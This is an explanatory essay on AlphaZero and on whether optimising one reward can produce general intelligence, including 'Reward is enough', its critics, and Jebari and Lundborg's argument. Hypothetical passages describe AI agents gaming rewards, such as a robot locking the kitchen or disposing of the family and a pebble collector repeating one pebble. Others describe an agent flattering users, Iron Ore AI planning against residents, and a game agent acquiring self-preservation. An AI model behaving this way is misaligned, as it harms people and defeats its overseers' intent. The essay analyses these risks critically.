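# Can optimising for narrow tasks produce general intelligence? AlphaZero and the argument from missing self-models

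## What AlphaZero is, and what "narrow" and "general" mean

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, made public in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and then beat a champion program in each. The only measure of success in its training was the result of the game. Some people think that the same kind of training, in a richer world than a board, would eventually produce general intelligence. Others think that such a system can never become general because it has no broad goals, no general model of the world and no model of itself.

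A *narrow task* has a fixed set of situations, a fixed set of actions and a fixed measure of success. Winning at chess is the standard example. *General intelligence* is the ability to achieve many different goals in many environments, including ones that were not part of training. AlphaZero learns by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error to increase a number called the *reward*. It receives a reward only at the end of a game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training changes the *policy*, the rule a system uses to choose its next action.

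Two papers by Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a 2017 preprint, gave the method and the first results. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the peer-reviewed account published in *Science* in December 2018, reported a new training run and much longer matches.

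### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero's developers gave it the exact rules of each game, which it uses to generate the position that follows any sequence of moves, detect the end of a game and score it. (MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its own substitute for the rules.) Silver and colleagues list what else they built in, chiefly the grid layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a length limit after which an unfinished game of chess or shogi counts as a draw. That list is short by the standards of computer chess. Stockfish, which AlphaZero later played, evaluated positions using hand-designed features such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

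Instead of those features, AlphaZero uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a position and outputs a list of probabilities, *p*, with an entry for each possible move, and a single number, *v*, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, on the scale from −1 to +1. Before training, the parameters are random, and so is AlphaZero's play.

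The network does not choose the move by itself. It steers a lookahead procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero takes over from DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set the procedure out in full. The search runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. At each step the simulation takes the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

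U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average value found so far after that move. P is the probability that the network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. U is therefore a bonus for moves that have a high P but few visits. As the visits increase, U shrinks and the choice of move depends mostly on Q.

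For example, suppose a player has three legal moves (A, B and C), c is 1, and nine simulations have run.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The network gave A a higher probability than B, and most of the early simulations went there. But the positions after B have had higher values, so the tenth simulation tries B. It reaches a new position deeper in the tree, which the network values at 0.60 for our player. B's average rises from 0.30 to 0.40 over three visits, and the eleventh simulation also tries B.

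AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. If moves A, B and C end up with 200, 560 and 40 visits, the search turns these counts into its own probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. In training the program picks its move at random with those probabilities, which keeps the games varied, but in a match it plays the most visited move, B.

### How the network improves

The search has corrected the network. On a glance at the position the network favoured A, and on a longer look, using nothing except the same network and the rules, the search came down for B. AlphaZero's training turns such corrections into lasting changes. The program plays both sides of a game in this way (this is *self-play*), and for every position it stores the search probabilities, which the papers write as π, and the final result, *z*. It then adjusts the parameters, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

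loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, which sums over the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third penalises large parameters, to keep the network from fitting accidents of the data. (Its c is a different constant from the one in the search.)

Suppose the network had valued the position at 0.20 and our player won. The first term is (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64, and the second is about 1.09. If training later moves the value to 0.30 and the move probabilities to 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, the two terms fall to 0.49 and 0.91. The next time a similar position occurs, the network will give A a lower probability, and the search will start from a better guess and reach further. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes this loop as a queue of self-play games in which the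 new games are slightly better than those the network has been learning from, because each move comes from a search.

AlphaZero's loss rewards accurate prediction of which moves the search favours and of who won, but it has no term for winning itself. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore classes this fitting step as supervised learning, meaning learning from given answers. It classes the whole system as reinforcement learning because self-play and search keep producing better answers to fit. The common claim that AlphaZero maximises one thing is true in the sense that the search and the value estimates together steer play towards winning. The search favours moves with high estimated value, and training ties those estimates to real results.

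### What the training achieved

Silver and colleagues trained a network for each game in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. They used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, chips built for neural networks) to generate the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. The 2018 run used 16 of the newer chips, and training for Go took far longer.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
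| Self-play games, 2017 run | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time, 2017 run | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time, 2018 run | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| 2017 match, 100 games | 28 won, 72 drawn, 0 lost | 90 won, 2 drawn, 8 lost | 60 won, 40 lost |
| 2018 match | 155 won, 6 lost of 1,000 | 91.2% won | 61% won |

AlphaZero's first chess result against Stockfish, which the Chessprogramming wiki gives as 28 wins and 72 draws, drew a good deal of protest. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* recounts complaints that AlphaZero had run on a supercomputer and that DeepMind had crippled Stockfish. The 2018 match answered most of these. Each side had three hours per game plus fifteen seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as it used in its own world championship. AlphaZero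 also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, and it still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, so whatever its hardware advantage, it was not winning by looking at more positions.

The Go result needs more caution because AlphaZero's opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind had trained for 700,000 steps. DeepMind trained the final AlphaGo Zero for 3.1 million steps over 40 days, and neither paper reports a match between AlphaZero and that version.

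### Player, search and training process

The name "AlphaZero" covers three different things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

The name "AlphaZero" can refer to three things. The first is the trained player, which is the network with the parameters training gave it. It can choose a move from a position without any lookahead. The second is the player with its search, which runs the same network many thousands of times before each move in a match. This is the version that beat Stockfish. The third is the training process, a separate procedure that generates games, computes the loss and changes the parameters. It doesn't run during matches, so a trained AlphaZero doesn't learn from the match games it plays.

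AlphaGo Zero is far stronger with search than without it. Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger side should win about three games in four. The bare network, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) contains similar figures for KataGo, a later Go program. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, at about 2,738 on a scale of human ratings. With 512 simulations per move, its estimated rating is about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. That estimate assumes that rating gaps between versions of the program carry over to games against people, so the exact number is less reliable than the size of the gap.

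AlphaZero shows the same pattern. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) replayed its games with the search switched off and found that performance dropped considerably. The paper suggests that the network never learns an optimal policy, only one good enough for the search to build on. Researchers who test AlphaZero now tend to say which version they are testing. For example, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) treats its chess network as three players: one that uses only the move probabilities, one that uses only the value estimate, and one that adds a search of 400 simulations. So the claim that AlphaZero is superhuman is about the network and the search together, and the search depends on rules that people wrote down.

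Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network from scratch for each of chess, shogi and Go, and transferred nothing learned from one to another, so no single player mastered all three games. The chess network cannot accept a Go position without modification. It takes an 8 × 8 board described in 119 layers and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network takes a 19 × 19 board in 17 layers and chooses among 362. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, but holds that some element of general learning must lie in the structure the three networks share.

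The method did carry over from game to game. The three runs used the same algorithm and network architecture and almost the same settings, which was a real advance on programs like Stockfish that people would have to redesign for another game. The method is thus more general than any player it produces, but it still has limits. It suits two-player games in which the players have opposed interests and both see the whole board, and it needs exact rules so that it can play millions of practice games without risk. Silver and colleagues made a modest claim for it in *Science*, calling it a step towards a system that could learn to master any game.

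### A measure of general intelligence

"Many goals in many environments" is vague, and one well-known attempt to make it exact is ten years older than AlphaZero. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned each part of it into mathematics. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is anything that receives the actions and returns the next observation and reward. The goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment settles what earns it. The agent's score is

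Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π now stands for the agent and μ for an environment. In words: take every environment that a computer program could describe, work out the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, multiply by a weight that is larger for simpler environments, and add everything up. V is the expected total reward, which by stipulation never exceeds 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 and one that takes 30 bits counts for about a billionth.

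If the shortest description of chess took 500 bits, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a machine that played perfect chess and did nothing else would add at most 2^(−500) to its score by playing chess, a decimal with 150 zeros after the point. In every other environment, it would earn reward only by luck. Legg and Hutter make this argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, follows the table nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner would be hopeless at chess, but it would discover which of two buttons gives a reward, and that kind of learning is enough in a great many simple environments.

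A trained AlphaZero network for chess scores low for the same reason. The training process is harder to score. The measure gives credit for learning, since an agent can use its whole history to choose an action, and AlphaZero certainly learns during training. However, Legg and Hutter's environments don't come with rules, so someone would have to supply them before AlphaZero's method could run. An agent also gets no practice games before the rewards start to count. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. AlphaZero falls between the two, because its makers would have to give it the new rules and train a new network, but wouldn't have to redesign it.

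No algorithm can compute K, so nobody can calculate a score for AlphaZero or anything else. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition, not a practical test. They justify its weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The dispute matters little for AlphaZero, because any weighting spread over many environments and not concentrated on chess will give a pure chess player a low score. The choice of weighting matters far more for comparisons between two broad learners. The measure treats generality as a matter of degree, and Legg and Hutter are not sure that humans would score especially well, given how much of the brain serves our particular senses.

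Every agent in Legg and Hutter's framework has only one objective, to maximise reward. This includes AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. An agent's generality depends on the range of environments in which it can succeed at this. So the complaint that AlphaZero has only one objective must rest on something more specific, such as the fact that its reward only ever came from one game.

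The question is whether the kind of optimisation that trained AlphaZero, applied to a narrow task or a richer one, could produce a generally intelligent system. Nobody in the debate thinks that a trained chess network is already one. Sceptics make three claims about AlphaZero. First, it has one objective, the result of a game, and so no goals that could direct its behaviour elsewhere. Second, it has no general model of the world, because it can predict only what follows from a move, using rules that people gave it. Third, it does not reflect on its own learning. The training process changes the network from outside, and the player has no information about this and no way to steer it, so at least one kind of self-model appears to be missing.

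## The case that maximising one reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, four DeepMind researchers argue that a general intelligence needs only one objective (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They hypothesise that intelligence serves to get as much reward as possible, and that abilities such as perception, memory and planning matter to an agent because they help it do this. On this view, nobody has to give the agent a separate objective for each ability. The paper uses AlphaZero as evidence, while sceptics object that the system has only one objective, the result of a game. David Silver, the paper's lead author, had played a central part in building AlphaZero.

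### How one reward could call for many abilities

Silver and colleagues begin with a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels so they don't steal the store. The squirrel gets no separate reward for a good memory, but it needs one to avoid going hungry. In another of their examples, a kitchen robot is rewarded only for cleanliness, which a person checks from time to time. The robot must tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they are. To do really well, it must also follow conversation closely enough to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess.

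Silver and colleagues argue that the choice of reward hardly matters. They imagine an agent that receives a reward of +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To maximise that reward, it might need to understand how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation that collects them. The agent needs such varied abilities because of the environment in which it has to earn its reward. They say an environment *demands* an ability when agents can't succeed there without it, and they expect the natural world to demand most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence.

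A designer can always get an ability by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding a program for each grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues grant this but make a stronger claim, that maximising one reward will produce abilities nobody specifically rewarded. They think this also explains why an ability exists and how it fits with the others. An animal that has to cross a river, unlike a program trained only to tell crocodiles from logs, needs the distinction to stay alive and has to use it when deciding when to swim.

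"Reward is enough" treats general intelligence in the same way. The paper defines it as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, except that the goals all arise in one environment instead of being spread over many. An animal has to forage, fight and flee within one life in one world. A fruit-eater may find a new tree every day and have to cope with an injury or a drought, and nobody tells it when one task ends and another begins. The paper argues that an artificial agent with a sufficiently varied stream of experience would need the same flexibility, even if its only reward were battery life.

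This falls short of generality in the usual sense. Foraging and fleeing are subgoals that an animal pursues because they serve its one reward. A squirrel that is brilliant at avoiding hunger still won't collect pebbles when asked. Similarly, an agent trained to keep its battery charged might have every skill another job requires and still not do the job, unless doing what people asked also kept it charged.

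### AlphaZero as evidence

Before AlphaZero, researchers in computer Go treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate abilities with separate objectives, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero had one objective, winning, and its training produced abilities that already worked together. It found new opening sequences, played safe when ahead, and balanced influence (loose control over a wide area) against territory (secure possession of a smaller one). When its developers applied the same method to chess, it learned different abilities, such as keeping its pieces mobile. Silver and colleagues conclude that maximising wins "proved to be enough, in a simple environment such as Go", to produce a variety of specialised abilities.

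"Reward is enough" does not claim that mastering Go or chess yields general intelligence. It describes its examples as far narrower than the environments that animals face, and its reasoning rules the claim out. No chess position requires the player to recognise a face or understand a sentence, so a program can maximise its reward at chess without being able to do either. The hypothesis also predicts that a chess network will be unable to play Go, because broad abilities develop only in an environment that demands them.

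AlphaZero learned skills that experts had named and studied separately, without a separate objective for each. This supports the larger hypothesis, but only in one of the easier cases. Go doesn't involve language or cooperation, so AlphaZero's success doesn't show that the same holds for them.

### Needing an ability and learning it

Silver and colleagues make a claim about what the best behaviour in a rich environment would contain. They also conjecture that trial-and-error learning will find that behaviour, but this conjecture could be false even if the first claim is true.

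Suppose that a squirrel with no memory for places can find at most 60 nuts in a winter, and that a squirrel with a good memory can find 90. Any squirrel that finds more than 60 must then have some memory, and the same logic holds for every ability that an environment requires. But now suppose that a half-formed memory uses energy and often sends the squirrel to the wrong tree, so that a squirrel with one finds only 55. A learner that starts at 60 and keeps only the changes that improve its results will stay at 60, even though the best behaviour in this forest includes memory.

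The conjecture is that powerful learners in complex environments will develop general intelligence in practice. Silver and colleagues argue that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its reward, any ability that its environment repeatedly demands must eventually appear. The forgetful squirrel does not meet this condition. The paper offers no theoretical guarantee of how much experience learning will take, since the rate depends on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's built-in tendencies. It also acknowledges that environments can be constructed in which learning fails, and that a good agent may need "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". The part of the paper that is close to certain therefore doesn't explain how to build a general intelligence, and any such explanation would have to come from the conjecture about learning.

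Silver and colleagues argue that although a single reward defines success, the agent can learn from everything it observes on the way to that reward. This is their answer to the objection that a single number seems very little to learn from. The agent can predict what it will see next, watch other agents, and estimate future reward from its present situation, so it has something to correct at every step. AlphaZero estimates future reward in this way, and so learns something from every position of a game that brings only one reward.

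### Is the hypothesis too vague to be wrong?

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, the data scientist Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He mainly objects that it is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the candidate doctor in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

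Roitblat also sees a return of behaviourism, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's programme of explaining what animals and people do by what has earned them rewards. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that a person looking at a painting might say "Dutch", or "hideous", or suggest lunch, and that Skinner could only insist afterwards that some feature of the painting must have prompted the remark because of a past reward. Roitblat thinks that supporters of the new hypothesis can likewise always think up a reward that any given ability might have served.

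The charge of circularity is half right. If "intelligence" just means success at goals, then part of the hypothesis is true by definition. But perception, memory and language can be defined without mentioning reward, and the claim that a particular environment requires them could easily be false. The kitchen robot, for example, could lock the door. A kitchen that nobody uses stays clean and passes every inspection, and the robot needs no language and no understanding of children to keep it that way. Similarly, if the pebble-collecting agent is rewarded each time it collects a pebble, it can keep dropping and picking up the same one without learning anything about tides. Whether a reward requires broad abilities depends on whether there is a narrow way to get it, and this has to be checked case by case, but Silver and colleagues mostly say that the agent must "presumably" have the abilities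 in question.

Roitblat's worry about explanations made up afterwards applies more to animals than to machines. Nobody knows exactly what reward, if any, a squirrel's brain maximises. With an artificial agent, engineers specify the reward before training and can then see what the agent learns to do, so they can test the conjecture about learning.

### What people built into AlphaZero

Roitblat also criticises AlphaZero itself. The program did not have to find out that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that stacking the stones in a pile is not a move. He thinks its designers supplied most of the intelligence when they reduced the game to a search through legal moves. He cites a neural network from 1986 that seemed to learn the past tenses of English verbs from examples alone. Critics later showed that the researchers' encoding of the sounds already contained the information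 the network needed. Roitblat sees no evidence that AlphaZero could learn even a different kind of board game, such as Monopoly. A general intelligence would have to work out its own way of representing a problem, and people still do that for the machine.

The 2021 hypothesis allows agents to start with some knowledge. Silver and colleagues point out that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, and they expect designers to give artificial agents some knowledge too. They hold only that the share of learned knowledge must grow as an environment becomes richer, because no designer can foresee everything. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it doesn't make AlphaZero better evidence for it. AlphaZero learned within a problem that people had already laid out, and a large part of what the critics want explained is how a machine might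 lay out a problem for itself.

Roitblat adds that reward can only select among available actions, not create new ones. A mouse in a cave, for example, does not learn to fly like a bat. This seems to me the weakest of his points, because the mouse can't fly for lack of wings rather than through a failure of learning.

Silver and colleagues define the agent as only an animal's decision-making and treat its body as part of the environment, so they don't expect learning to give an animal wings. Simple actions can also combine into behaviour that nobody specified. AlphaZero's designers gave it the legal moves, and it combined them into strategies that were new to human players.

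Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, makes a better version of the objection in *Reward is not enough* (2022), which separates optimisation from invention. Someone who wants to get a message through a noisy line can send it several times, and trial and error will find the number of repeats beyond which sending it again isn't worthwhile. With a block code, the sender instead adds a short summary to each block of data, which the receiver uses to repair errors. Adjusting the number of repeats will never lead to this idea. Glukhov thinks that inventing it takes an agent that can imagine something outside its past experience. Silver and colleagues list new technology among the things that a pebble collector may need to develop, but they don't explain how trial and error would arrive at it.

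### One number for many goals

Some reinforcement learning researchers object to the assumption that reward is a single number. Real agents have several aims that conflict, and adding them up with fixed weights can make a sensible compromise impossible. Suppose that a kitchen robot can work in three ways, with these scores:

| Way of working | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 10 | 0 |
| Painstaking | 0 | 10 |
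| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If the weights for speed and care add up to 1, the balanced way always earns 4, and at least one of the others earns 5 or more. So an owner who wants the balanced way will never get it by changing the weights.

The owner could get it with a different single number, though, by making the reward at the end of the job the lower of the two scores. The balanced way then earns 4 and the others earn nothing. Silver and colleagues say that one reward can express many kinds of trade-off, including aversion to risk, and the example supports this. A few preferences can't be expressed this way. If the tiniest gain in safety must outrank any gain in speed, and both vary continuously, no single number can represent the ranking.

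A change of priorities causes more trouble in practice. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car trained on one fixed mixture of speed, comfort and economy has to learn again, while a car that kept separate estimates for each could reweight them. But an agent with a single outside reward might develop separate estimates of its own, much as evolution, which selects for reproduction, produced animals with separate drives for food and water. The objection gives engineers a good reason to keep separate estimates, but it doesn't show that a single reward cannot lead to general intelligence.

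### How much of the work the environment does

If the environment requires the abilities, reward may explain very little. Roitblat compares the hypothesis to advising people to become wealthy by accumulating money, with the method left to circumstances. Glukhov points to simulated markets in which traders with no intelligence produce realistic trading patterns because of the market's rules.

Silver and colleagues accept that the environment shapes which abilities an agent develops, but they deny that intelligence depends on the environment's details, noting that human brains acquire sophisticated abilities in every culture. The environment alone clearly doesn't determine an agent's abilities, since a beetle and a squirrel can live in the same forest and have different ones. Glukhov's traders give us reason not to infer from complicated results that the agents are clever, but they don't show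 that a cleverer trader would gain nothing.

The objection shows how much somebody has to provide before learning can start. The environment must be rich, give reward often enough to learn from, and survive the agent's mistakes. Go and chess met the last two conditions unusually well, and self-play supplied an opponent that improved at the same pace as the learner. A kitchen robot that practised one dinner an evening would need about 120,000 years to match AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess. Researchers have tried to close this gap by training agents across many simulated tasks.

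### Who sets the reward outside games

Unlike chess, a kitchen has no built-in definition of winning. Glukhov rejects the claim that a robot maximising cleanliness must acquire social intelligence. The robot could keep the kitchen clean for ever by getting rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a designer has to add constraints and check them again whenever the family gets a parakeet or has a baby. The robot can't learn by trial and error that it must not kill. It therefore still depends on human intelligence to supply the constraints, and it needs more of them as it becomes more capable.

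This is a serious objection to building such a robot, but a weaker objection to the hypothesis than Glukhov thinks. A machine that could dispose of a family that resisted would need perception, planning and a fair understanding of people. The example shows that maximising a simple reward may produce a capable agent that nobody should want. Silver and colleagues do not discuss this possibility in their 2021 paper, though they do suggest that people could supply the reward through feedback, for aims of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind.

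Four years later, Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who also co-wrote the paper, took up the problem in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They distinguish two ways of using human judgement. An expert can read a cake recipe and rate it, or someone can eat the cake and report how it tasted. They call the second kind of reward *grounded*, because it measures a consequence. With the first kind, the agent can never do better than what the expert can recognise in advance. Exam results, heart rate, energy use and carbon dioxide levels could all serve as grounded rewards.

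Silver and Sutton state the original hypothesis more cautiously than the 2021 paper did. They say there is "an argument" that a single grounded signal may be enough for broad intelligence, but concede that pursuing one signal doesn't, on the face of it, produce a system that people can steer towards whatever they want. The agent's subgoals may not match other people's goals. They propose making the reward itself adjustable. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output the reward as a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asked to get fitter, or on exam results if the user asked to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction would correct the network over time, so a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning from measurements.

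The scheme would spare designers from foreseeing every situation, which answers part of Glukhov's complaint. But users can correct only the mistakes they notice, and some mistakes can't be corrected in time. An agent that learns to raise its users' satisfaction may also learn to flatter them. Silver and Sutton present the idea as a sketch and say other approaches may be possible.

### From games to a company

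In the 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero did not progress from simulations, where problems are closed and rewards exact, to the open-ended problems of the real world. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, achieved much greater breadth, and most of the field turned to them. Silver and Sutton think something was lost in this shift, because a system that imitates people is unlikely to get far beyond what people know. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years, act in the world through computers and instruments, and plan by predicting what their actions will do.

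Their main example of the transition is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians over many years, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that learning from experience can go well beyond the human examples it starts from. But mathematics suits this method because a proof checker gives an exact verdict at no risk, as the rules of chess do, and fitness and language teaching have nothing comparable.

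Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was starting a company in London called Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers large language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge, and wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, Kahn (2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. The company's backers include the venture capital firm Sequoia and the British government's Sovereign AI (2026).

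Ineffable Intelligence calls its planned system a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement from Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a system that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. This goes further than AlphaProof, which had human proofs to start from. It is closer to AlphaZero, which started from random play, but AlphaZero was given the rules of its games, and this system would not be given rules for how the world works. Huang and Lin are investors, so they have reason to describe the plan generously.

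Ineffable Intelligence does not appear to have published any technical result by early October 2026. PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026) announced in June that the company had signed an agreement for computing power. It has also hired experienced researchers. Kahn reports that three of the six new "cofounders" worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, which may matter to a company whose founding hypothesis didn't specify the algorithm. The money and the hires show that investors and experienced researchers take the conjecture seriously, but they aren't evidence that it is true.

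Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations for as long as it runs. If they are right, no simulator can fully replace the rich environment that the 2021 hypothesis requires, and at least some learning has to happen in the real world, at real-world speed.

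## The argument that AlphaZero cannot become a general agent

A richer world might not help a machine become a general agent if it wants only to win at chess. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that AlphaZero lacks the kind of desire a general agent needs and could never acquire it by getting better at what it does.

Karim Jebari, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and his co-author Joakim Lundborg were responding to a scenario from the literature on AI risk, which they attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this scenario, a machine built for one narrow purpose keeps getting better at it, begins to improve itself, and becomes an agent with broad aims.

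### From beliefs and desires to general agency

Their argument has five premises:

1. An agent can act only if it has both beliefs and desires.
2. An agent is general to the extent that its desires are *productive*, which means that they can direct its behaviour in a diverse set of situations.
3. The world can correct an agent's beliefs, but new desires come only from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence.
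4. An unproductive desire cannot produce a more productive one.
5. A specialised agent such as AlphaZero has only unproductive desires.

It follows that a specialised agent cannot make itself general.

Jebari and Lundborg take the first premise from the standard philosophical theory of action, which goes back to David Hume. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. A better map helps travellers reach a destination but doesn't give them one. Neither state requires consciousness, because Jebari and Lundborg follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour they help to predict, even a thermostat. On this view, a thermostat's only desire is to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain reading. It has no desire about the room, so it never closes the blinds on a hot afternoon, and it will chill a cool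 room if the sun falls on the thermometer.

A dog or a rabbit, by contrast, has desires that guide it almost anywhere. A rabbit's hunger, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, produces a desire to eat the salad, and in another place the same hunger would produce a different desire. The variety of situations matters, not the number. AlphaZero can deal with vastly more chess positions than a rabbit will ever eat meals, but they are all chess positions.

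Jebari and Lundborg say that AlphaZero wants to arrange the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position, not to win chess matches. A machine that wanted to win matches, and knew enough about the world, would try to persuade people to play against it. The desire to make as many paper clips as possible is also productive, because a machine with that desire would take up chess if beating AlphaZero would get it more paper clips. Getting better at chess will never make AlphaZero want paper clips.

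The third premise rests on the philosophical idea of *direction of fit*: a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world match it. Someone who believes it is raining can look out of the window and find out that it isn't, but looking can't show them that they were wrong to want rain. Jebari and Lundborg support the fourth premise with an example from chess. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not the reverse. They conclude that a desire never produces one broader than itself.

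### What the argument does not rule out

Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion is more modest than their article's subtitle, "why AlphaZero cannot become a general agent". They accept that people or natural selection could produce a general artificial agent. They deny only that a specialised agent could become general "through an endogenous process (i.e. self-improvement)". The words in brackets, and a phrase saying that "human agents" could create general agency, are in the published abstract but not in the one posted with their open preprint in December 2019.

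The conclusion is also about agency, which they separate from intelligence. A cat is a general agent though not an especially clever one, whereas AlphaZero is brilliant at chess but not general. On their account, a machine that wanted paper clips and knew almost nothing would already be a general agent, but it would have almost no general intelligence. Conversely, a system might be able to do a great variety of things when asked and have no broad desires of its own.

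*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates the complexity of an agent's goals separately from its generality. An agent at the lowest level of generality can master one task, such as a game, but can't transfer its abilities even to closely related tasks. That describes AlphaZero's chess player well without referring to its goals, although under the same scheme more general agents are expected to set their own objectives. The second premise is therefore best read as a definition of general *agency*. Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that a narrow aim can't lead to general *intelligence*.

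### The objections they consider

Jebari and Lundborg imagine a machine, Iron Ore AI, instructed to produce pig iron from iron ore. It is so limited that its makers take it for a specialised machine. As it learns more, it discovers that there is ore under towns, that the quickest way to get it is to remove the towns, and that the residents will object. It starts planning how to stop them. Jebari and Lundborg say that the machine was a general agent from the start and only lacked intelligence, even though it seems to have turned from a specialised agent into a general one. They doubt that anyone would build such a machine by mistake, but leave a full defence of that view for another occasion.

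The physicist Max Tegmark raises another objection. He describes a computer game in which a character earns points by saving sheep in a maze and can be killed by a wolf. Tegmark says the computer learns that a dead character saves no sheep, and so acquires a desire to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down moves gives the highest score. If it had learned self-preservation, it would also avoid other predators in the maze, and they say it wouldn't.

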